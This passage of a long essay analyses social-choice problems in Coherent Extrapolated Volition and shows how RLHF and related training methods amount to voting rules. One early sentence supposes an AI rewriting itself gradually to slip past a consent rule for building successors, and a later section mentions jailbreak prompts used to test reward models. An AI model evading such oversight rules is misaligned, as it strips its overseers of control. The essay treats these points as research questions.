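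Suppose such an AI is about to build a more powerful successor, and somebody proposes that the successor represent only some of the parliament's members. Every member it would represent votes for the proposal, and the rest vote against. If those in favour have enough votes, they permanently shut out the others. None of the voting systems the workshops tried reliably prevented this.

Members might be more careful if they looked ahead. Suppose five members share the future's resources equally. Three of them could build a successor without the other two, and each would then have a third. But two of those three could then drop the other one and take half each. If the three knew in advance who would be dropped next, that member would refuse to join. If they didn't know, each would have a 2/3 chance of getting half and a 1/3 chance of getting nothing. That averages a third, which is more than the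 fifth they started with, so only members who dread being shut out would refuse.

Gafni studied voters who look ahead in this way, in groups of four and five people using weighted voting. These voters keep some rules that short-sighted voters would abandon, including some with a higher product of everyone's expected utilities. This is encouraging, but the groups are very small, and Gafni gives no general result for larger ones.

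Members of a moral parliament act as if each proposal wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, and this might also help. Before anyone knows which proposals will come up, members would benefit from agreeing to vote against any successor rule that leaves somebody out. But members who expect to get the first chance to exclude their opponents might refuse. Extrapolated people would probably know whether they were in that position, because they are supposed to know what the AI knows.

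The workshops' other remedy was a special rule for building successors, which might require every member's consent. The rule would need a definition of "successor" with no loopholes, which the participant who reported the problem thought would be hard to write. An AI could rewrite itself a little at a time without building anything that obviously counts as a new AI. A successor could also represent every member but give some of them a millionth of the weight. Gafni has a similar doubt about constitutions that set a higher threshold for changing the rules. An ordinary majority can often vote itself control over budgets, appointments and emergencies, which can be enough to make the higher threshold meaningless.

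## Who counts, and how the count could be manipulated

CEV's designers must first decide whom to include, and a majority could later use the starting rule to drop some of those people. Baum calls the designers' decision the question of standing, and argues that it can matter more than whether an AI follows society's views at all. Baum searched for earlier work on social choice in CEV and found only a 2010 paper by Tarleton. The search missed the LessWrong threads of 2011 and 2013, but only the thread on Harsanyi's theorem covered whose preferences to include at any length.

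### Voting on who may vote

A group can't settle its own membership by voting, because somebody first has to decide who takes part in that vote. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. Baum points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates the problem of deciding who gets a vote with the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic each held a referendum, while the British government spoke for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have wanted to ask the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and a referendum on which electorate to use would raise the same question. Robert Dahl and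 Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't solve the problem.

Arrhenius is less pessimistic. He thinks democracy can be an ideal about who should have power, as well as a procedure for making decisions, and that such an ideal can determine who belongs in the group. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?*, he favours giving people power over the decisions that affect them. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* lists this among three main answers. The other two would give a say to everyone subjected to a decision, or to people who share a nationality or culture. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds both leading answers, including everyone affected and including everyone subjected, unsatisfactory.

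Neither is easy to apply to CEV. A very powerful AI would affect almost everybody, including animals and people not yet born, and its choices would determine who is born. Baum gives the example of *posthumans*, people whom technology has changed so much that they no longer count as ordinary humans. In one poll, most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing people. If only humans have standing and they would still oppose these technologies after extrapolation, posthumans may never exist. If possible posthumans have standing too, their wish to exist counts against the humans' wish to stay as they are.

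The same difficulty arises for future people in general. Each possible future has its own inhabitants, most of whom would probably be glad to exist. An AI that counted only the people who will actually live would need to know which future it would choose before it knew whose wishes to count. If it counted everyone who might live, and there were 100 trillion such people, today's eight billion would have less than 0.01% of the votes.

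### Why Arbital counts the living

Arbital proposes to extrapolate every living human being, and gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- Including them might be a mistake, and one that would be hard to undo. If people would decide on reflection that animals should count, their extrapolated volitions will say so.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other suffering animals.
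- Animals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they won't get angry if somebody takes over the world without them.

Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify the AI's builders in extrapolating only themselves. The builders might also be wrong to include everyone else, and might find something horrible in other people's volitions. So the argument rests mostly on the third reason. Living people can object to the project, and "everyone alive" is what game theorists call a *Schelling point*, an obvious choice that people can settle on without further argument. The dead don't qualify, though a supermajority of extrapolated people could still decide to include them.

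But babies can't object to the project any more than pigs can. Arbital includes babies out of kindness, and also because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and a rule with no exceptions is simpler. Those are decent reasons, but people born next year will also live in that future, and someone who cares about animals will think it unkind to ignore them.

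The better argument for starting with a narrow group is that its members can widen it later. They could use their influence to protect animals or represent future generations, whereas a starting group that included animals might not be able to remove them. But widening the group depends on the goodwill of those already in it. In Britain, many middle-class men gained the vote in 1832 and were then slow to extend it to workers, whose votes would have diluted their own.

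A wider group also agrees on less. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as more people are included, until nothing specific is left. That seems right about specific wishes, though nearly everyone could still agree that they don't want an AI to kill them. Under CEV's coherence rule, adding members with unusual wishes would tend to make the AI do less.

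Baum notes that if each copy of an AI had a vote, whoever could run the most copies could outvote humanity. But refusing them all a vote because they are numerous would resemble apartheid, in which a minority disenfranchised the majority. Copies of the same AI could share one vote, but someone would have to decide when two copies had grown different enough to need separate votes.

### Equal weights and the contributors' check

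Even if everyone agreed on who belongs, they might disagree about how much each person counts. The commenter on Arbital's page who thought equal weights would give powerful people a reason to fight also imagined five people proposing different weightings. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive. Bob wants equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to include everybody who ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. Three of the five would gain from their own proposals, and the commenter saw no strong Schelling point among the proposals.

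Under equal weights, a person with a thousandth of the world's influence would have one eight-billionth, a drop by a factor of eight million. The commenter accepted that enormous wealth would make up for this if people only wanted happy, normal lives. It wouldn't satisfy those who care what happens to the world as a whole. But weighting by influence would also give people something to fight over, because anyone who grabbed more influence before the count would get more weight.

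Arbital keeps equal weights and gives the project's contributors a veto. It imagines that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily allow the creation and abuse of artificial people as long as they had rights themselves. The contributors are in the other 10%. Arbital's procedure has three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and they accept or reject the result without being able to edit it.
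2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors again accept or reject the result.
3. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

There is little ground for objecting on behalf of the excluded parts, because if it is acceptable to act without regard for others, the contributors may exclude those parts regardless of the objection.

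The AI also has to delete extrapolated people's worries about the veto. Otherwise these people might want whatever the contributors would accept, and the contributors could use the veto to choose the outcome. The AI also stops the contributors from rejecting an acceptable result in the hope of a better one at the next stage.

This is a stronger safeguard than Yudkowsky's Last Judge, because it doesn't depend on one unextrapolated person and allows a second attempt. But the result still depends heavily on the weights. If one investor supplied 60% of the contribution and the check used a weighted majority, that investor's volition alone would decide. The check also wouldn't prevent abuse that the contributors would tolerate.

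The filter in the second stage can remove too many people. In the earlier example of groups of 51 and 49, everyone's favourite outcome is for the other group to serve their own. If they would all pursue it regardless of the other group's welfare, the filter leaves nobody to extrapolate. Cederborg's rule, which ignores certain wishes about other people, would keep all 100.

### Lying on a ballot

After the designers have fixed who counts and for how much, people can still try to influence the result. In an ordinary election, they can do this by voting dishonestly. If everyone in the valley votes honestly under plurality rule, the town wins with five votes, against four for the reserve and three for farmland. But the four who want the reserve prefer farmland to the town, and if they vote for farmland, it wins by seven votes to five.

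Voters can also gain by lying under Borda's rule. The reserve and the town tie at 13 points. If one of the five who rank T, R, F claims to rank them T, F, R, the reserve drops to 12 and the town wins outright. But if four or five of them do this, farmland wins, which is the use they like least.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1973 and 1975 that almost every voting rule has this weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the exact conditions. If a rule accepts every profile, always returns exactly one winner, and has at least three possible winners, then either it is a dictatorship or, in some profile, somebody gets a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. A rule that never rewards a false ranking is *strategy-proof*.

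Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, derives the theorem from the fact that strategy-proof rules are *strongly monotonic*. Under such a rule, a winning option still wins after people change their rankings, as long as nobody has moved it below an option they used to rank it above.

To see why, suppose the town wins, then Ann changes her ranking and farmland wins. If she preferred farmland all along, she could have got it earlier by falsely submitting her new ranking. If she still prefers the town, she can get it back by submitting her old one. Neither can be true under a strategy-proof rule, so her change can make farmland replace the town only if she switched from preferring the town to preferring farmland.

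Suppose that a strategy-proof rule picks the town in the valley. If everyone moves farmland to the bottom of their ranking, the town still wins, so the rule picks the town over the reserve in a straight choice. The town also wins if everyone moves the reserve to the bottom, so the rule picks it over farmland too. The winner must therefore beat each of the others in a straight choice. The rule can't settle these choices by majority, because then every use in the valley would lose to another. In general, its straight choices must form a ranking that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the one against dictators, so by his theorem there is a dictator.

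Majority rule is strategy-proof when there are only two options, and so is choosing the median person's favourite when preferences are single-peaked. Some theorists take comfort from the fact that, under some other rules, working out a successful lie takes an impractical amount of computation. That would be little comfort if voters had powerful AIs to help them.

### Strategy-proof rules that use chance

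Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether drawing lots could help prevent manipulation. One of his examples draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by lying, because a false ranking can only switch a person's vote to the option they like less in the pair drawn. In the valley, each of the three uses beats one other, so each has a 1/3 chance of winning.

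The scheme has an obvious flaw. If the planners add a second reserve that everyone likes slightly less than the original, the new reserve still has a 1/6 chance of winning, because it wins whenever the draw pairs it with farmland.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme based on rankings is a lottery over rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ballot or lets only two fixed options win. If there are at least three options, and the scheme never picks an option that everybody ranks below another, it must be a random dictatorship, though people's chances of being drawn may differ. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, notes that the chances are equal if the scheme treats voters equally. Aanund Hylland extended the result to schemes that use people's utility functions.

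Gibbard regarded all these schemes as "grossly defective". Only an ordinary dictatorship is left if a scheme must also never return a lottery when everybody would prefer a different one. Random dictatorship fails this test in the example of the groups of 51 and 49, where everyone would rather live side by side than draw a dictator at random.

*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that the less chance a strategy-proof scheme gives to options that everyone ranks below the same alternative, the closer it is to random dictatorship. Allowing such options a small chance therefore doesn't gain much. Lederer instead relaxes strategy-proofness, requiring it only for people with certain utility functions. One of his rules picks an option for certain if all but at most k people put it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship.

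This rule can reward lying, though it might seem to protect CEV from a few fanatics. Suppose k is 1 and ten of the valley's twelve people put the reserve first. Ann ranks farmland first, the reserve second and the town last, and the twelfth person wants the town. If Ann is honest, farmland and the town each have a chance of 1/12. If she claims to want the reserve most, it wins for certain. She gives up the chance of farmland but removes the risk of the town, so she does better by lying unless she prefers farmland to the reserve at least as strongly as she prefers the reserve to the town.

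In general, the gap between a person's first and second choices must be at least k times the gap between their second choice and their last. To disregard 1% of humanity, k would have to be 80 million. Hardly anybody has preferences like that, so the rule would reward people for lying about their preferences.

### Changing the voters instead of the votes

CEV would have an AI work out what people would want instead of asking them to fill in ballots. If the AI can do this, false statements won't mislead it. It would still have to choose which evidence to use, since people's behaviour, answers and brain data can conflict. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity, depending partly on the method.

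Part of the theorem still applies even if people's values are read perfectly. It compares two profiles that differ in one person's ranking, and that difference might come from a lie or from a real change of mind. Under plurality, the four who want the reserve would get an outcome they now prefer if they really came to like farmland best.

Adding up utilities has the same weakness. On the zero-one scale used earlier, the town beat farmland in the valley by 6.50 to 6.44, and each of the four valued farmland at 0.86. If one of them took a drug that raised this to 0.93, farmland would win by 6.51 to 6.50. By that person's original values, this small change of taste would replace the worst outcome with one nearly as good as the best.

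Extrapolation might undo a change someone made to their own tastes if they would reject it on reflection. But someone who could alter their tastes might also alter their views about which tastes to keep. Variance normalisation would even reward people for becoming fanatics who want only one particular future.

A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagined a subtler trick, in which people arrange in advance to become utility monsters only if the AI's rule would reward it. An AI surveying humanity's preferences might then find that someone had already done this. Mennen replied that the rule could limit everyone's utilities to a fixed range. This would stop people from multiplying their utilities, but not from changing their tastes as the person with the drug did.

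People could also manipulate the count by changing who exists. Mennen's theorem assumes a fixed population, and a commenter pointed out that this leaves the AI open to attacks that create, kill or modify people. Mennen's first suggestion was to count everyone alive at the *singularity*, here meaning roughly when the AI takes charge. That would reward people for having children who share their values, and for killing people who don't.

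Random dictatorship doesn't prevent this. If the four who want the reserve each raise two children who agree with them, the reserve's chance rises from 4/12 to 12/20. Elections have the same weakness in principle, but a commenter who replied to Mennen didn't think it a decisive argument against democracy. Killing opponents is not a practical way to win an American election. But elections recur, whereas the AI might take its count only once. The same commenter suggested that the equivalent of killing opponents might then be the United States deciding "to nuke Russia immediately before the singularity."

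The discussion produced several possible fixes:

| Whom the AI counts | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive at any time between an early date and the singularity | Gains from killing, since the dead still count | Gains from having like-minded children |
| Everyone alive on a date already past | Gains from both | The AI must reconstruct people who have died, and younger people don't count |
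| Everyone who ever lived | Gains from killing, and most of the gains from births | The AI must reconstruct nearly all of them |
| Everyone, with less weight for those who kill or have children to gain influence | Gains from both, if it works | Somebody must define cheating and judge motives |

The commenter who proposed reducing the weight of cheats called it a "dumb solution" because they had no precise way to define justice. It is also unclear why a child should count for less because of a parent's motives, but if the child counts fully, the parent's plan has worked.

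A past date is the hardest of these to manipulate, provided the AI also uses people's values as they stood on that date. Otherwise propaganda, or an AI company's products, could still influence the outcome by changing what people want. But using those past values would mean ignoring honest changes of mind since then, except where extrapolation would have produced them anyway. The AI would also have to use surviving records to work out the values of people who have since died, so someone might still gain by killing people and destroying their records.

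An early cutoff date also excludes more people every year. Mennen's example was the date of a comment written in 2013. Baum estimates that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, so that date would now exclude roughly a fifth of living people. Baum thinks excluding children may matter little as long as their parents count, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But a child excluded by that date may be an adult with different views from their parents by the time the AI counts.

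## Voting theory in the training of AI systems

Companies that train language models already combine many people's present preferences, though nobody can yet extrapolate a person's volition or combine the extrapolated volitions of eight billion people. Researchers have worked out which voting rules the companies' methods amount to.

A language model first learns to continue text. Its developers then show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often without drifting too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

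To set the scores, developers usually assume that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88% chance. This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, treats disagreement as noise, as if everyone had the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes. When people have different preferences, fitting the scores combines them, whether or not the developers intended this.

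### One score for everybody

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fitted scores put the answers in the same order as Borda's rule, which ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives. The proof assumes plenty of data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a separate score for each answer. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for scoring tournaments in 1929.

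With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because if the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

Suppose the three uses for the valley were three answers, and the twelve people were the raters. The reserve and the town each win 13 of their 24 comparisons, and farmland wins 10. The best fit gives the reserve and the town equal scores and farmland a score 0.34 lower. It predicts that seven of the twelve prefer the town to farmland, when seven actually prefer farmland.

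When majority preferences form a cycle like this one, the scores also depend on which pairs the raters saw, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The reserve gets the highest score if nearly all the comparisons are between the reserve and farmland, and the town does if nearly all are between the town and the reserve.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority choice on each pair before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

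The Borda count's vulnerability to near-duplicates matters more here than in elections, because a language model can word the same answer in hundreds of ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates split one share. This requires a measure of how far apart two answers are, and CEV would need a similar measure for possible futures.

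### When the majority's choice loses

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people ranking three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but Borda's rule gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

To test whether training behaves this way, they simulated 2,048 comparisons by such a population and trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour. After RLHF, the model nearly always answered red, but when they left green out, it nearly always answered blue.

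They also trained a copy with a form of Nash learning from human feedback. These methods skip the scores and train a model against versions of itself to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. The ideal solution is a maximal lottery. This copy answered blue nearly every time, whether or not green was an option. When three people's preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy settled on green, although the preferences gave no reason to favour it.

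The experiment confirms the theory for one question with three one-word answers and simulated people. It doesn't settle whether blue is the better answer. Red is everybody's first or second choice, and if the two people who rank blue last detest it, red may well be the fairer result. Siding with the majority is also a doubtful reason to use a maximal lottery for CEV, since the lottery would let the group of 51 make the 49 serve them.

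Researchers also dispute how often RLHF fails in practice. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked why RLHF works so well if it violates so many conditions from voting theory. They answered that it respects majorities under assumptions about the data that they consider mild.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and slightly prefer to read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though low-income students lose far more than the others gain. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average utility of each answer from comparisons like these.

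Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose the better of two answers more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. The number β measures how reliable they are.

Suppose including the grant information lowers utility by 0.05 for each of 80% of users and raises it by 1 for each of the other 20%. If β is 1, the first group picks the answer without the information only 51% of the time, and the second group picks the answer with it 73% of the time, so the answer with it wins 54% of all comparisons. If β is 100, hardly anyone makes mistakes, and that answer wins only 21%. Mistakes are useful here because they reflect how little the majority cares.

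The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. If each person makes one comparison and β is large, every method has cases where the best possible result is on average about β/2 times as good as the one it delivers. Nash learning's worst case matches this limit. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and the loss can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour.

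CEV couldn't rely on mistakes in this way, because extrapolated people would presumably choose consistently, and their comparisons would then show only the order of their preferences. The calculation also assumes that a given difference in utility makes everybody equally reliable. This way of comparing utility between people gives less influence to those who answer carelessly, and it is as hard to defend as the 2011 proposal to measure utility by the firing rate of neurons.

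Better questions would recover some of the missing information. According to Halpern and colleagues, under some assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to work out which kinds of preferences exist in the population. Response times also carry information about how strongly people feel.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda's rule satisfies the Pareto condition, but a real reward model may not. It can't store a separate score for every possible answer, so it calculates scores from features that answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that the best-fitting scores can then rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

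Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens using an example with one rater. Suppose the rater cares a lot about accuracy and a little about politeness. Answer A is much more polite than B and just as accurate. Answer C is slightly more accurate than B and slightly less polite. The rater likes A best and prefers C to B. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in politeness, so if the model can only put limited weight on its features, the best fit puts nearly all of it on politeness. The model then scores B higher than C, even though the rater prefers C.

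With several raters, disagreement has the same effect as a limit on the weights, because any large gap between two scores fits some rater's choices badly. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists for two more flexible kinds of reward model, polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. For models that just add up weighted features, balanced data can remove the problem if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, but the resulting scores can still go against majority preferences.

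The raters in this analysis can also be principles. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are treated as the voters, an answer that is worse than another on all three might still get the higher score.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured such reversals in real rankings. They used data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question for debate, and fitted scores to samples of 500 groups. They compared the standard method with one that directly penalises every unanimous or majority preference that the scores reverse:

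| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| With the penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% |

This is a large improvement, but the reversals were counted among the same statements used to fit the scores, so the comparison does not measure how well either method would rank new statements.

An AI carrying out CEV might face the same problem. It would probably have to approximate billions of people's preferences with something much smaller, and a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition in theory could violate it once approximated.

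### Protecting the people who lose

In training data, the competing "voters" are often labeling instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a set of comparisons in which half the labels marked the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on both kinds.

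Their fix estimates a range of scores for each answer and uses the low end, so an answer some people would find terrible scores badly even if most would like it. The best version cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Yudkowsky's coherence rule has a similar aim, since it gives more weight to "no" than to "yes".

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose between two answers with the probabilities fitted by RLHF. They found that such a model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as drawing a random rater for each question and answering as that rater would. If raters are consistent and the mix of raters is the same for every question, this is random dictatorship. It becomes Borda's rule only when developers make the model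 always give the highest-scoring answer.

One study estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, and calculated how each would fare under several methods of combining those preferences. RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising total utility all left some people worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random. Setting a floor that nobody could fall below prevented this but lowered the average. Most of the drop came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet.

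Like the veto backed by a random draw, this floor would protect hardly anyone if the options were possible futures.

Guaranteeing something to everyone can also give one party a veto. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) considers a developer choosing between versions of a model that make different trade-offs between refusing harmless requests and obeying harmful ones. Each affected party accepts or rejects a proposed lottery over the versions, so if every party must accept, one demanding party can rule out every lottery. Keeping the old version is still a choice by the developer, just as staying silent under CEV is a choice by the AI.

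A chatbot can also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that does this for groups that may overlap, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the best single lottery was 1.08 times as good as the method's result, and 1.28 times as good as the result of ordinary Nash learning. This approach suits choices like coffee and pizza toppings, but it can't settle what to do with a valley that everyone shares.

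### Combining principles and opinions

Some developers give a model a written list of principles, a *constitution*, to guide its training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to write one, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, and favoured proposals that had support in both.

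About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers trained one model on each set of principles. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

Requiring support in both groups is a simple version of the coherence rule. But the vote only decides which principles go on the list. As Halpern and colleagues note, somebody still has to decide what happens when principles conflict, and popular principles can conflict, as the popular wishes for long lives and a stable population did.

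The *Habermas machine*, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, combines opinions instead. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and Schulze's voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. Nasipuri and colleagues used rankings that this machine produced.

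More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

Of these systems, this one comes closest to CEV's aggregation step because it applies a voting rule to predicted preferences. But it predicts only how people would react to a paragraph, given the views they already hold, and they can read the paragraph and object. A statement can also win support by being vague, which a decision about the valley could not.

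Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on the social network X, looks for agreement across political divides. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that the system estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater sharing the note's political slant, and subtracts that part. It shows a note only if what remains is high enough, so praise from a large group that already agrees with the note isn't enough. This is a working test of coherence, but it applies to short factual notes, and a note that fails doesn't appear.

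### What separates this from CEV

All these methods take people's opinions as they are. The raters may be tired, misinformed or in a hurry, and the textbook chapter warns that training then treats the effects of fatigue as preferences. CEV would try to correct such errors before combining opinions, so success in combining raw opinions is no evidence that anyone could correct the errors.

The options are also few and easy to inspect. A rater compares two existing answers that somebody else chose. Training has to generalise from the answers people rated to new ones, but a mistake there usually produces one bad reply. In CEV, the AI would have to generate the options, and each would be a whole future.

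Raters' preferences count because a company hired them or because they use its product. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that RLHF already weights people differently, through who enters the pool of raters and how much each contributes. People outside the pool have a weight of zero. Few people would accept this for CEV, but chatbot developers can exclude people this way because those who dislike one chatbot can usually use another.

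Finally, developers can correct a model after training it. If a chatbot stops telling poor students about grants, they can collect new comparisons and retrain it. CEV is also meant to let people replace its starting rule, but only through a procedure that its designers would have to get right beforehand. Randomness is also easier to accept in a model that answers millions of questions than in an AI that makes its largest decisions once.
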